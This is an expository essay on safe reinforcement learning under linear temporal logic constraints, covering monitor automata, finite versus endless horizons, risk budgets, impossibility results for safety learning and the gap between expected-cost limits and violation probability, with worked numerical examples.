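*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses a computer network example to show what can go wrong when costs depend only on how a run ends. One computer has to send a packet to another, and the requirement is "always safe". On the first route, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the second, a hacker steals the packet with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. Only the second route can satisfy the requirement, so it is the right choice.

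Suppose the designer gives the end state "received" a recurring cost R and "stolen" a recurring cost S, and the learner minimises the long-run average cost per step. The route with the reader always ends in "received", so it averages R. The route with the thief averages pS + (1 − p)R. This is lower than R only if S is lower than R, so the designer would have to give "received" a higher cost than "stolen".

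With p = 0.1, the natural choice of R = 1 and S = 10 gives an average penalty of 1 on the reader's route and 1.9 on the thief's, so the learner picks the route where the hacker reads everything. Swapping the two penalties gives averages of 10 and 9.1, and the learner picks the right route. But with the swapped penalties, a third route on which a thief took every packet would average 1, and the learner would pick that one instead.

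"Received" covers packets that the hacker has read as well as those that nobody has touched. A single penalty at the moment of reading wouldn't help, because its contribution to the long-run average shrinks to zero. A monitor for "always safe" solves this by entering its accepting state when a hacker reads or steals the packet and staying there, so the penalty of 1 recurs at every later step. A run that violates the requirement then averages 1 and any other run averages 0. The average over many runs is therefore the probability of violating the requirement, which is 1 for the reader's route and p for the thief's.

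Voloshin and colleagues instead consider only policies that satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability, and use costs to choose among them.

### What memory costs

A plain invariant needs only two automaton states, one for "no violation so far" and one for "violated". Other requirements can need many more. Goodall and Belardinelli write two for Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to return to the surface for oxygen. One tells the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never to run out of oxygen and never to let an enemy hit it:

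□((surface ∧ ○¬surface) → □(surface → diver)) ∧ □¬out-of-oxygen ∧ □¬hit.

The arrow means "if … then". The automaton for this formula has five states: the submarine has not yet been at the surface, is at the surface without a diver, is at the surface with a diver, has dived since being at the surface, or has violated the requirement. The rules about oxygen and enemies add no states, because breaking either one leads straight to the violation state.

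The formula also applies the inner □ one step too early, because "always" includes the present state, from which the submarine dives. Read literally, the formula makes a submarine that starts at the surface without a diver break the rule with its first dive. Adding a "next" before the inner □ would fix this, and the automaton would then need only four states.

The other requirement looks simpler:

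□(diver → ◇≤30 surface).

Whenever a diver is on board, the submarine must be at the surface within 30 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give the automaton for this requirement 31 states in their main text and 32 in an appendix. Counting them gives 32: one for when no deadline is running, 30 to track how long the current deadline has been running, and one for a missed deadline. A second diver doesn't need a separate clock, since one trip to the surface meets both deadlines.

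The length of a formula is a poor guide to how much memory it needs. The automaton needs a separate state for each group of histories that must be treated differently from now on. With a deadline, these groups include one for each possible number of steps remaining, so a deadline of T steps needs T + 2 states. Sampling the game twice as often almost doubles the number of states needed for the same deadline in seconds. Two unrelated deadlines of 30 steps can need 31 × 31 + 1 = 962 states, because the monitor has to track every combination of the two clocks.

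If a learner keeps a table with an entry for each state and action, the automaton multiplies the table's size. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's tests combines a 15-by-15 grid with a 22-state automaton, which turns 225 states into 4,950. When their learner had to visit these combined states one by one, it converged slowly and reached only a low probability of safety.

With a technique called counterfactual experience, the learner doesn't need 22 times as much experience to fill the larger table. The automaton has no effect on how the robot moves, and its table is known in advance. After observing one move from s to s', the learner can therefore work out what would have happened from (s, q) for every automaton state q and update the entries for all 22 at once. The larger table still takes up more memory.

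In Seaquest the input is a screen image, and a table of all possible images would be far too large. Goodall and Belardinelli's version for such problems doesn't build the product MDP. The program still runs the automaton to compute the cost at each step, but the policy receives the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which summarises what has happened so far. Training the network to predict the cost pushes it to retain the relevant history. How accurately it tracks a 30-step deadline depends on the training, whereas in the product MDP the count is exact.

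### A counter that the policy doesn't receive

Belzner and Wirsing's experiments use the simplest kind of memory, a collision counter. With n_c as the count and n_max as the limit, φ is "no collision now, or n_c ≤ n_max". The requirement "at most n_max collisions" then becomes the invariant □φ, and the total cost is the number of collisions above the limit.

The counter starts at 0 and can increase only after a move, so it doesn't count a collision in the starting state. If the limit is one collision, an episode that starts with a collision and has another later still passes.

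A monitor can decide whether an episode passes with only n_max + 2 states, one for each collision count from 0 to n_max and one for "over the limit". The grid has 625 pairs of positions, so there are at most 1,875 product states for a limit of one and 3,750 for a limit of four. But the policy receives only the coordinates of the robot and the obstacle, so for the same positions it chooses the same action whether or not the robot has reached the collision limit.

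This can reduce performance, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the robot reaches the same junction twice in an episode, and each time it can take a shortcut with a 40% risk of a collision. The limit is one collision. A policy that receives the counter can take the shortcut the first time, and take it again only if there was no collision. It averages 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 shortcuts per episode and never exceeds the limit.

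Belzner and Wirsing train deterministic policies, so without the counter the policy has to do the same thing both times. It either takes no short cuts, or takes both and exceeds the limit with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is more than the 10% their grid problem allows. Even if some other input distinguished the two visits, the policy could take only one short cut without any risk of exceeding the limit.

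Leaving out the counter probably does less harm to the training itself. Belzner and Wirsing's algorithm makes small random changes to the policy and scores each variant on a whole episode, so it never estimates the future penalty from a single state. An algorithm that does would have to assign one value to each pair of positions, averaging over episodes in which the next collision carries no penalty and episodes in which it carries a penalty of 1.

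### "Next", "until" and "eventually"

Belzner and Wirsing also define costs for the other operators, and state that the total is zero exactly when the formula holds. For "next φ", the total is the cost of the first transition. Even this rule requires some memory, because the same transition adds nothing to the total if it happens later in the episode.

"Until" needs a different kind of formula. For "φ until home", let a_k be 1 if s_k violates φ and 0 if it doesn't, and let b_k be 1 if the robot is not home in s_k and 0 if it is. The total for "always φ" is a_0 + a_1 + … + a_n. Belzner and Wirsing define the total for "until" recursively, and written out in full it is

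b_0 × (a_0 + b_1 × (a_1 + b_2 × (a_2 + … + b_n × (a_n + 1) … ))).

In run C, the robot reaches home and collides in the same state, s_3. There b_3 is 0, so the total is

1 × (0 + 1 × (0 + 1 × (0 + 0 × (1 + 1)))) = 0.

This is correct because run C satisfies "φ until home" even though it violates □φ. Run B collides once before getting home, so its total is 1, and run D collides twice, so its total is 2. If a robot never collides but also never gets home, every b_k is 1 and the innermost bracket makes the total 1. In general, the total is the number of collisions before the robot first gets home, plus 1 if it never does.

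The penalty for a collision in s_k is a_k × b_0 × b_1 × … × b_k. It depends on whether the robot has been home at any time up to then, so the total is not a plain sum of step penalties. On the grid, episodes end when the robot gets home, so the difference has no effect. If the robot could keep driving afterwards, no later collision would be penalized.

The multiplication also distorts the total if the costs aren't 0 or 1. If each state away from home had a cost of 10, a collision in s_2 would add 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 to the total, and the same collision one step later would add 10,000. The total would still be zero exactly when the formula holds, but its size would be a poor measure of how badly the robot had behaved.

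Adding a monitor with the states "not home yet" and "been home" makes the total penalty a sum of per-step penalties again. The designer gives a penalty of 1 for each collision while the monitor is in "not home yet", and another 1 if the monitor is still in that state when the episode ends. The state must then also show when the episode is over, for example through a step counter.

"Eventually home" means the same as "true until home", so every a_k is 0 and the total is b_0 × b_1 × … × b_n. This product is 0 if there is a visit home at any step, and 1 otherwise. Adding the b_k instead would measure delay, as the goal costs in Zhang and colleagues' system do.

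In a finite episode, the monitor applies the penalty for failing to get home at the last state. An endless run has no last state, and "eventually home" has no bad prefixes, so the monitor never reaches a step where it can apply the penalty.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, illustrates this with an agent that delivers packages near a river. People sometimes fall in and can't climb out. If they are in no danger of drowning, the agent's duty is to rescue them eventually. No finite run can violate that duty, so Dargasz concludes that safety constraints alone can't enforce it. If people drown after a time, "rescue them before they drown" is a safety property, and a monitor can attach a penalty to the step at which the agent is too late.

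But adding a deadline changes the requirement. Dargasz points out that "before they drown" no longer reflects that an early rescue is better than a late one, and gives the agent no reason to help someone who is stuck but not drowning. She also distinguishes this duty from "never push anyone off the bridge", although both are safety properties. The agent can avoid pushing people just by refraining from certain moves, but to prevent a drowning it has to find the person and reach them in time, which is much harder to discover by trial and error.

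Requirements without bad prefixes need a different kind of automaton. In another example from Voloshin and colleagues, a robot has to walk back and forth between an office and a coffee room forever. An automaton for such a task accepts an endless run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Bozkurt and colleagues turn this condition into a reward instead of a penalty. The agent earns a small reward r each time it visits an accepting state, and the discount factor is 1 − r in accepting states and 1 − r² in all others. As r approaches 0, the total discounted reward approaches 1 for a run that keeps returning to accepting states and 0 for a run that stops doing so.

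For any fixed r, though, the total separates the two kinds of run less cleanly than a cost of zero separates safe episodes from unsafe ones. With r = 0.01, the value Bozkurt and colleagues use in their experiment, a run that stays in accepting states forever totals 0.99, and a run that leaves them permanently after 500 steps totals about 0.98.

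## How does "always within the episode" differ from "always, without end"?

People who say a delivery robot should "never collide" usually mean that it should not collide at any time, including long after its training episodes end. A total cost of zero is a weaker guarantee, because it depends only on the states of one finite episode, s_0 to s_n.

In an appendix, Belzner and Wirsing use a bounded operator, □≤n, to relate the two readings. An endless run s_0, s_1, s_2, … satisfies □≤n φ when every state from s_0 to s_n satisfies φ. They state that a finite episode with n transitions satisfies □φ exactly when any endless run that begins with that episode satisfies □≤n φ. The continuation doesn't matter because both conditions depend only on the same n+1 states.

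Neither condition covers any state after s_n. If a robot stays clear of the obstacle from s_0 to s_50 and hits it in s_51, the total cost of its 50-step episode is zero. The run through s_51 satisfies □≤50 φ but violates □≤51 φ, and therefore also violates the unbounded □φ.

An endless run satisfies □φ only if it satisfies □≤n φ for every n. The probability of □≤n φ therefore never rises as n grows, and its limit is the probability of □φ. If 95% of a robot's 50-step episodes are free of collisions, its chance of never colliding in an endless run is at most 95% and could be zero.

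### The same risk over a longer run

Suppose each step carries a 0.001 chance of a violation, independently of the others.

| Steps | Share of clean runs |
|---|---|
| 50 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005%, or about 1 in 22,000 |

To keep 95% of the 10,000-step runs free of violations, the designer would have to reduce the risk per step by a factor of roughly 200, to about 0.000005. On an endless run, any constant per-step risk above zero leads to a violation with probability 1.

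Belzner and Wirsing list this among the limitations of their method. They find it unclear how to interpret a probabilistic requirement for a system with no time bound, because "in the limit every possible event will occur almost surely". They suggest using rates (here, one violation per 1,000 steps), average rewards, or automata for endless runs instead.

Their reason applies to a constant risk, but risk need not be constant. If the MDP is finite and the policy depends only on the current state, every run almost surely ends up in a group of states that it revisits forever. If that group contains a violating state, the run will eventually violate φ. If it doesn't, no violation can occur after the run enters the group. The probability of □φ is therefore the probability of reaching a group with no violating states without a violation on the way. "Always φ with probability 0.9" makes sense on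 an endless run, but nine runs in ten must reach a part of the MDP where the risk is exactly zero. This is possible on the five-by-five grid if the robot and the obstacle start apart.

### Did the task end, or did the clock run out?

When the robot on that grid gets home, the episode ends by termination because the task is over. If the robot uses up its 50 transitions first, the episode ends by truncation because the program stops, although the robot could have carried on. In Belzner and Wirsing's particle problem, every episode ends by truncation after 50 transitions.

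After termination there may be no s_{n+1}. Under Alpern and Schneider's convention that the final state repeats forever, a terminated episode with zero cost satisfies □φ without any time limit. The designer still has to check that the convention fits the task. If the robot stays parked on the target while the obstacle keeps moving, the obstacle can hit it.

After truncation, zero cost shows only that φ held through step n (□≤n φ). For example, one robot may reach home at s_4 while another waits in a corner until s_50. Neither collides, so both have zero cost, but only the first finishes its task. Researchers can distinguish these cases by recording why each episode ended.

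The distinction also affects training. Many algorithms use bootstrapping, in which the learner adds the reward for one step to its current estimate of the rewards that will follow from the next state. No rewards follow a terminal state, so there it adds zero. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends that the learner keep bootstrapping when an episode ends only because of a time limit. On a small grid with two goals, this change let the agent learn the best policy for an unlimited period, which is always to head for the more rewarding goal.

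*Learning to Locomote* (2020) examines the same choice for simulated walking robots, where the default limit is 1,000 steps. It reports that bootstrapping at the limit improves results significantly, especially for the two robots that reach the limit most readily. It also notes that researchers often don't document this detail. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats bootstrapping at the limit as standard practice.

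The same applies to costs. Suppose an episode reaches its time limit when a car is three steps from hitting a wall. If the program treats this as termination, the learner records a future cost of zero, so the episode doesn't teach it that the approach was dangerous. If the learner bootstraps instead, it adds the estimated cost of the coming crash, which it can learn from episodes where the car hit the wall before the time limit. Belzner and Wirsing's algorithm never bootstraps, so nothing that would happen after s_50 can influence its training.

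### Safe now, but too late to brake

A car drives towards a wall along a row of cells. At each step the driver lowers the speed by 1, keeps it the same or raises it by 1, up to a top speed of 10. The car then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. φ means that the car has not reached the wall.

At speed 10, a car braking as hard as possible still travels 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 cells. From 46 cells away, it stops one cell short of the wall. From 45 cells away, its distance falls to 36, 28, 21, 15, 10, 6, 3, 1 and then 0. The starting state and the next eight states all satisfy φ, but the crash is unavoidable from the start. If the episode ends within those eight steps, its total cost is zero.

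*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls a state viable if some policy can stay safe from there forever.

Xiong and colleagues find dangerous states by working backwards from the last step. At any earlier step, they count a state as potentially unsafe if every action has some chance of leading to a state that is potentially unsafe one step later. At the last step they count every action as safe, because its result lies beyond the horizon. For the car at speed 10, the same backward calculation gives these limits:

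| Steps left in the episode | Shortest distance that still counts as safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 6 | 40 |
| 9 or more | 46 |

A policy that receives the time as an input can exploit this. With three steps left, the car can be 25 cells from the wall at full speed and still finish with zero cost, although it would crash if the episode continued.

The designer can close this gap by replacing φ with a stricter condition, "the car can still stop in time", which at speed v requires a distance of more than v(v − 1)/2 cells. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the same distinction between instantaneous and persistent safety. Some of the methods it describes learn a value for each state, which is the highest danger level the agent will meet from there if it follows the best possible policy. The state is persistently safe if this value is within the limit.

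With the stricter condition, zero cost guarantees that in s_n the driver can still avoid the wall, but not that the policy will avoid it. To guarantee that, the designer has to show that from every state that satisfies the condition, the policy's action leads to another such state. Checking one step is enough because the same argument applies at every later step, so □φ holds without end.

### How far ahead does a danger show?

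For the car, looking nine steps ahead is enough. Thomas, Luo and Ma assume that there is a horizon, H*, such that any sequence of H* actions from any irrecoverable state leads to a violation. A planner that looks H* steps ahead can then detect irrecoverable states as well as unsafe ones.

In a deterministic MDP with finitely many states, H* always exists. A run that avoids violations for more steps than there are states must visit some state twice. The agent could then repeat that loop forever, so the starting state was recoverable. With infinitely many states, H* may not exist. If the car had no top speed, a driver at speed v who could no longer avoid a crash could still delay it for up to v − 1 steps, so no single H* would cover every speed. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) expects H* to exist when the controls act strongly enough on the system and the designer chooses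 a well-behaved set of unsafe states.

For random environments, Goodall and Belardinelli consider an agent that takes some action and then follows a given policy. They assume that if the probability of an eventual violation is at least a threshold, the probability of a violation within H* steps is also at least that threshold. Their examples are a car that is already too close to stop and a submarine that fails to surface before its oxygen runs out.

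Detecting a small risk per step requires a much longer horizon. With a threshold of 0.05, a constant risk of 0.001 per step reaches the threshold in 52 steps, while a risk of one in a million per step takes about 51,000. In the second case, a program that looks 50 steps ahead would calculate a total risk of 0.00005 and allow the action, although a violation is certain in the long run.

The assumption fails outright when the probability of an eventual violation exactly equals the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and an action has a 5% chance of taking the agent into a region where half the remaining runs end in a violation at each step. The probability of an eventual violation is exactly 0.05, but the probability within any finite horizon is lower. Lowering the threshold a little solves this problem, so slow dangers are probably the greater concern in practice.

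Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing H* until the agent reaches the desired safety probability. They also offer a rule of thumb, which is to set H* to the longest distance from the monitor automaton's start to its accepting state. For the requirement that the submarine surface within 30 steps, this gives 31, which is reasonable. For a plain invariant it gives 1, because a single bad state violates the invariant, but the car needs an H* of 9.

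### One long bound or a fresh short one

A designer can require that an entire n-step episode be safe with at least 95% probability, judged once at the start. Or the designer can require that, in every state the agent reaches, the next m steps be safe with at least the same probability. The second requirement sounds stricter because it applies at every step.

Over long runs, the m-step check can be much weaker. With a constant risk of 0.001 per step and m = 50, the agent passes the check at every step but almost surely violates φ eventually. If each block of 50 steps has at least a 95% chance of passing without a violation, the guaranteed chance for 1,000 steps is only 0.95^20, or about 36%.

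The repeated check is stricter about individual states, though. Suppose one episode in 25 takes a robot onto an icy slope where it is certain to crash, and the other 24 are clean. The single bound accepts this policy because 96% of episodes are clean, but the repeated check rejects it because a robot on the slope has no chance of avoiding a crash.

Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, study requirements that nest one probability inside another. In their example, the agent must, with a probability of at least 7/12, always remain in states from which its chance of avoiding a bad state forever is at least 7/12. It has a choice of two routes:

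- On the first, it reaches a completely safe state half the time. Otherwise it reaches a state from which it has a 1/2 chance of staying safe.
- On the second, it reaches a state from which it has a 2/3 chance of staying safe.

The first route is safer overall, with a 3/4 chance of avoiding the bad state. But half of its runs pass through a state where that chance is only 1/2, below the 7/12 limit, so it fails the nested requirement. The second route passes because two-thirds of its runs never reach a state below the limit. Minimising the total risk is therefore not enough when the designer also cares about the risk remaining in each state along the way.

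### Splitting a risk budget over time

If the designer accepts a total violation probability of ε, the agent needs a rule for how much of it to use at each step. Goodall and Belardinelli's agent has a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a backup policy, which learns only to avoid violations. Before the agent takes an action proposed by the task policy, a program estimates the probability of ever violating the requirement if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. If this probability is below the step's allowance, ε_t, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy for that step.

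The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so it is enough for the allowances to add up to at most ε. For an episode of T steps, the simplest choice is ε/T each. With ε = 0.05 and T = 50, that is 0.001 per step.

On an endless run, even a tiny constant allowance per step adds up to infinity. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore use a convergent series, which has a finite sum. In their example, the allowances ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) add up to ε.

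| Step t | Allowance from the series, ε = 0.05 | Allowance for 50 equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0012 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| 49 | 0.000012 | 0.001 |
| 999 | 0.00000003 | none |

The series assigns 94% of the budget to the first ten steps. After that, the agent has to act with almost no risk, even if the risks worth taking come later.

If the risks at successive steps are independent, an endless clean run is possible with nonzero probability only if the risks have a finite sum and none of them is 1. Risks that shrink toward zero don't always meet this condition. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of N clean steps is 1/(N + 1), which falls to zero as N grows. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance never falls below 1/2.

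Equal allowances also make the agent too cautious, as Goodall and Belardinelli point out. Suppose the only danger in a 50-step episode is a bridge with a 3% risk of slipping. Crossing would keep the total risk below the 5% limit, but 3% is well above the per-step allowance of 0.1%, so the agent never crosses. A running budget is more flexible, as long as the program doesn't subtract the same risk repeatedly. If the agent takes three steps towards the bridge, the same 3% risk lies ahead at each step, and subtracting it every time would count it as 9%.

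Goodall and Belardinelli instead subtract only each step's immediate risk from the budget, then divide the remainder by the probability of surviving that step. After the crossing, a budget of 0.05 becomes (0.05 − 0.03)/0.97, or about 0.021.

Their safety theorem for fixed allowances appears to need an extra condition, because its proof leaves out part of the backup policy's own risk. Take ε = 0.1 and two steps, each with an allowance of 0.05. Suppose every action in the first step has a 0.09 risk, and the backup policy then avoids all further risk. Its total risk of 0.09 is below ε, as the theorem requires. The program rejects the task policy's first action and uses the backup policy instead. If the agent survives, the program may then allow a task action with a 0.04 risk, which makes the overall risk 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04 ≈ 0.126, above the limit of 0.1. Requiring the backup policy's initial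 risk plus all the allowances to total at most ε would restore the guarantee.

### Why no discounted reward can replace "always"

Many researchers translate a temporal-logic formula into rewards and then run a standard learning algorithm. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Alur, Bansal and colleagues ask when the policy with the highest expected reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. The designer has to choose the rewards without knowing the transition probabilities, so the translation must work whatever those probabilities are.

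With discounted rewards, no such translation exists for safety in general. Suppose plan A has a 1% risk of a violation at the first step and no risk afterwards, while plan B has a 0.001% risk at every step forever. Plan A satisfies □φ with probability 0.99, and plan B satisfies it with probability 0. If the first violation costs 1 and γ is 0.99, the expected discounted cost is 0.0099 for plan A and about 0.001 for plan B, so the learner picks plan B.

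Raising γ to 0.9995 reverses the order, giving B a penalty of about 0.02 and A a penalty of 0.01. But if B's risk per step is one in a million, B again has the lower penalty, at 0.002. For any γ below 1, a small enough risk per step will mislead the learner. Alur and colleagues prove this for "eventually", note that the proof adapts to safety, and show that making rewards depend on the whole history doesn't avoid the problem. Goodall and Belardinelli's cost does avoid it, because they discount only after the violation.

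Long-run average rewards work for safety for the same reason the monitor's recurring penalty worked in the packet example. But no reward rule based only on the labels works for "visit b again and again" in every MDP.

Alur and colleagues also allow the designer to modify the MDP, as the product construction does. They then ask for a robust translation, in which a policy nearly optimal for the new problem is also nearly optimal for the original. They prove that no such translation from safety to discounted rewards exists if each step of the new MDP uses at most one step of the original MDP. A small change in the transition probabilities changes a discounted total only slightly, but the probability of □φ can drop from 1 to 0 when the risk per step rises from zero to one in a billion.

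### Two rooms that no sample can tell apart

Alur and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm, whether or not it uses rewards, is probably approximately correct (PAC) for safety. With a probability of at least 1 − p, a PAC algorithm outputs at most N policies that are more than ε worse than the best one, where N can be calculated in advance from p, ε, the size of the requirement, and the numbers of states and actions.

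The proof needs only three states. A robot starts in room 1, where it can stay or leave for room 2 through a one-way door. Both rooms are safe, but in one of them the floor has a tiny chance δ of giving way at each step, which drops the robot permanently into an unsafe state.

| | Faulty floor | P(□φ) if the robot stays in room 1 | P(□φ) if it moves at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| World X | room 2 | 1 | 0 |
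| World Y | room 1 | 0 | 1 |

No policy is close to optimal in both worlds. For example, to be within ε = 0.1 of the best policy in world X, the robot must stay in room 1 forever with probability at least 0.9, because moving eventually leads to a violation. In world Y, the same policy violates □φ with probability at least 0.9.

Now suppose an algorithm guarantees that N is one million, with p = 0.1, and let δ be 5 × 10⁻⁸. In either world, the floor holds for the first 2,000,001 steps with a probability of about 90%, so the learner usually gets no evidence of which world it is in. During those steps it outputs 2,000,001 policies, each of which is bad in at least one of the worlds, so more than a million are bad in the same world.

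To meet its guarantee in both worlds, the algorithm would have to do well for X in at least 80% of the runs without a floor failure, and for Y in at least 80% of them. It can't do both in the same run, so the two shares add up to at most 100%, short of the required 160%. A larger N doesn't help, because δ can be even smaller.

The argument assumes that runs are endless and that the learner can find out the probabilities only by acting and restarting. It also assumes that N may not depend on those probabilities. The learner does know the states, the actions and which states are unsafe. Dropping any one of the assumptions can change the result:

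- **Finite runs.** Over 50 steps, a faulty floor gives way with a probability of only 0.0000025, so both choices are nearly optimal. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that this is the dividing line: formulas that a fixed number of steps can settle are PAC-learnable, and all others are not. □≤n φ is on one side and □φ on the other.
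- **A known minimum risk.** If the learner knows that a faulty floor has a risk of at least 0.001 per step, it can test a room for 4,603 steps. A faulty floor would hold for that long at most 1% of the time.
- **Known transitions.** If the learner knows which transitions are possible, it knows which floor is faulty. Alur and colleagues mention an earlier PAC algorithm for temporal logic that assumes this knowledge.

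Goodall and Belardinelli give a sample size for their method when it estimates the transition probabilities, but the sample size depends on H*. Computing it therefore requires information about the probabilities that a PAC algorithm isn't allowed to have. The required number of visits to each state-action pair grows with (H*/ε′)², where ε′ is the permitted estimation error. In the two rooms, with δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ and a threshold of 0.05, H* is about one million. Even with ε′ as large as 0.05, (H*/ε′)² is about 4 × 10¹⁴.

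### What learning in the limit recovers

Researchers can still prove that a learner eventually finds a correct policy. Earlier methods needed a parameter set to an extreme enough value to guarantee this, such as a small enough reward r in Bozkurt and colleagues' work. Alur and colleagues explain that the value required depends on the unknown transition probabilities. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) therefore describes such methods as learning a proxy for the formula.

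*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) removed this dependence by using average rewards. It covers all ω-regular requirements, a class of conditions on endless runs that includes everything in linear temporal logic. Representing all of these requires rewards with a finite memory of the past, and such rewards work whatever the transition probabilities are. The paper also proves that a learning algorithm can converge to an optimal policy, which settles two questions that Alur and colleagues had left open.

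*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds an ordinary reward as a second objective. Its optimality proof applies when a parameter β is below a threshold.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, keep safety as a separate constraint. In their example, one action is always safe and reaches the target half the time, and another leads to an unsafe state 40% of the time and otherwise reaches the target. With the formula "always safe and eventually at the target", the best policy takes the second action, which succeeds 60% of the time. If each run must be safe with probability at least 0.9, the best policy takes the second action a quarter of the time. It then reaches the target in 52.5% of runs, and 10% of runs are unsafe.

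Their algorithm repeatedly tries every action in every state, estimates the transition probabilities and calculates the best policy for the estimated MDP. They prove that both the excess risk and the shortfall in performance almost surely shrink to zero. They also show that if the constraint must hold with probability 1, some optimal policy needs no memory beyond the state of the product MDP.

Wagner and colleagues also translate the problem into average rewards, but converting the objective and the constraint separately doesn't work. In one example, the agent has to visit two states infinitely often, one for the objective and one for the constraint, which it can do by alternating between them. But each conversion gives a reward only if the agent settles into a particular loop, and the two loops differ. No policy can receive both rewards, even though some policies satisfy both requirements.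 They solve this by adding actions that commit the agent to a region of the MDP and making both rewards depend on that choice.

These results do not establish how long learning takes. In the two-room example, a robot in the faulty room would spend 20 million steps there on average before the floor gave way. Until then, the learner may recommend the wrong room, and its data would not show the mistake.

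## What does a limit on expected cost say about the chance of a violation?

If an episode's total cost is zero, the episode never violated φ. A constrained MDP, however, limits the expected cost, which is the average total cost over all the episodes a policy can produce, weighted by their probability. A policy that meets a low limit may still violate φ often.

### The equivalence survives only at zero

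If costs are non-negative, the expected cost is zero exactly when the probability of a violation is zero. If violations have probability zero, the total cost is almost surely zero, so the expected cost is zero. Conversely, if an episode contains a violation with probability p > 0 and each violation costs at least m > 0, the expected cost is at least p × m, which is positive. Costs that depend on severity may have no such minimum, but if p is positive, the total cost still exceeds some fixed positive amount with positive probability, so the expected cost is still positive.

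On the five-by-five grid, a collision with probability zero can't happen, because there are only finitely many episodes of a given length. The particle's position varies continuously, so an event with probability zero, such as landing on one exact point, can still happen.

No finite test can confirm that the expected cost is zero. A policy that violates φ in 0.3% of episodes has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test episodes without a violation.

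Above zero, the two quantities separate. With costs of 0 and 1, the total is the number of violating states. It is 0 in a clean episode and between 1 and n+1 in any other, so averaging gives

P(violation) ≤ expected cost ≤ (n+1) × P(violation).

The expected cost is the probability of a violation multiplied by the average number of violating states in episodes that have at least one. The first inequality becomes an equality if no episode has more than one violating state, and the second becomes an equality if φ is false in every state of every episode that has a violation.

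Compare two policies over episodes with 50 charged states. Policy A violates φ in only 1% of episodes, but in all 50 states of those episodes. Policy B violates φ in 40% of episodes, once per episode.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 1% | 40% |
| Violating states in each of those | 50 | 1 |
| Expected cost | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A limit of 0.45 allows B but not A, although B is 40 times as likely to violate φ. Choosing B may be right if a violation means a few seconds of discomfort, because B causes less discomfort overall, but it is clearly wrong if a single violation wrecks the robot.

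Changing the limit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the designer wants at most 10% of episodes to contain a violation. With a limit of 0.1, every policy that passes meets this requirement, but A fails despite its 1% violation rate. To admit every policy with a violation rate of 10% or less, the designer would have to raise the limit to 50 × 0.1 = 5, but then a policy with five violations in every episode would also pass.

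The guarantee also depends on m, the smallest cost of a violation. If a light scrape has a cost of 0.1, a policy that scrapes an obstacle once in every episode meets a limit of 0.1. In general, the probability of a violation is at most the expected cost divided by m, so the bound becomes useless if very mild violations have a cost near zero.

Goodall and Belardinelli consider expected-cost limits often inappropriate where safety is critical, because they enforce safety only on average.

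### Seven ways to write the constraint

Wachi and colleagues sort the constraints in common use into seven formulations. The first limits the expected total cost, and the second limits the expected number of unsafe states. A third limits the expected cost at each step separately. A fourth, the joint chance constraint, limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. The other three must hold almost surely. One of them limits the total cost of an episode, another keeps the cost of each step below a constant limit, and the last does the same with a limit that varies over time.

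The next table applies several of these to policies A and B, without discounting. It assumes that B's violations are spread evenly over the 50 states, so each state violates φ with probability 0.008.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most 0.45 | fails (0.5) | passes (0.4) |
| Expected cost of each state at most 0.009 | fails (0.01) | passes (0.008) |
| Probability of any violation at most 0.1 | passes (0.01) | fails (0.4) |
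| Total almost surely at most 1 | fails (sometimes 50) | passes (never above 1) |
| Cost of each state almost surely 0 | fails | fails |

If every limit is zero, all these constraints allow the same policies, namely those that almost surely satisfy □φ. The choice between them matters only if the designer tolerates some violations.

The constraint in the second row of the table has the same fault as the one in the first, although checking each step separately may look stricter than checking the total. It limits how likely each state is to violate φ, regardless of whether those violations fall in the same few episodes or in many different ones.

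Only the joint chance constraint directly limits the share of episodes with a violation, yet the survey lists just four algorithms for it, compared with more than 20 for limits on expected total cost. Expected costs are convenient because they add up in the same way as rewards. The expected value of "reward plus λ times cost" is the expected reward plus λ times the expected cost, so a standard learning algorithm can handle the two together. Whether an episode has at least one violation isn't a sum over steps, and Wachi and colleagues describe the chance constraint as quite challenging to solve directly.

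Many researchers therefore replace the chance constraint with a stricter limit on the expected number of unsafe states. Wachi and colleagues justify this with the union bound, the rule about sums of probabilities that also lets a designer split a risk budget over time. The union bound gives the first of the two inequalities above, which makes the replacement safe, but the stricter limit also excludes policies like A. The argument requires an undiscounted sum, but the survey's definitions of both expected totals use a discount factor below 1.

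### Turning a 90% requirement around

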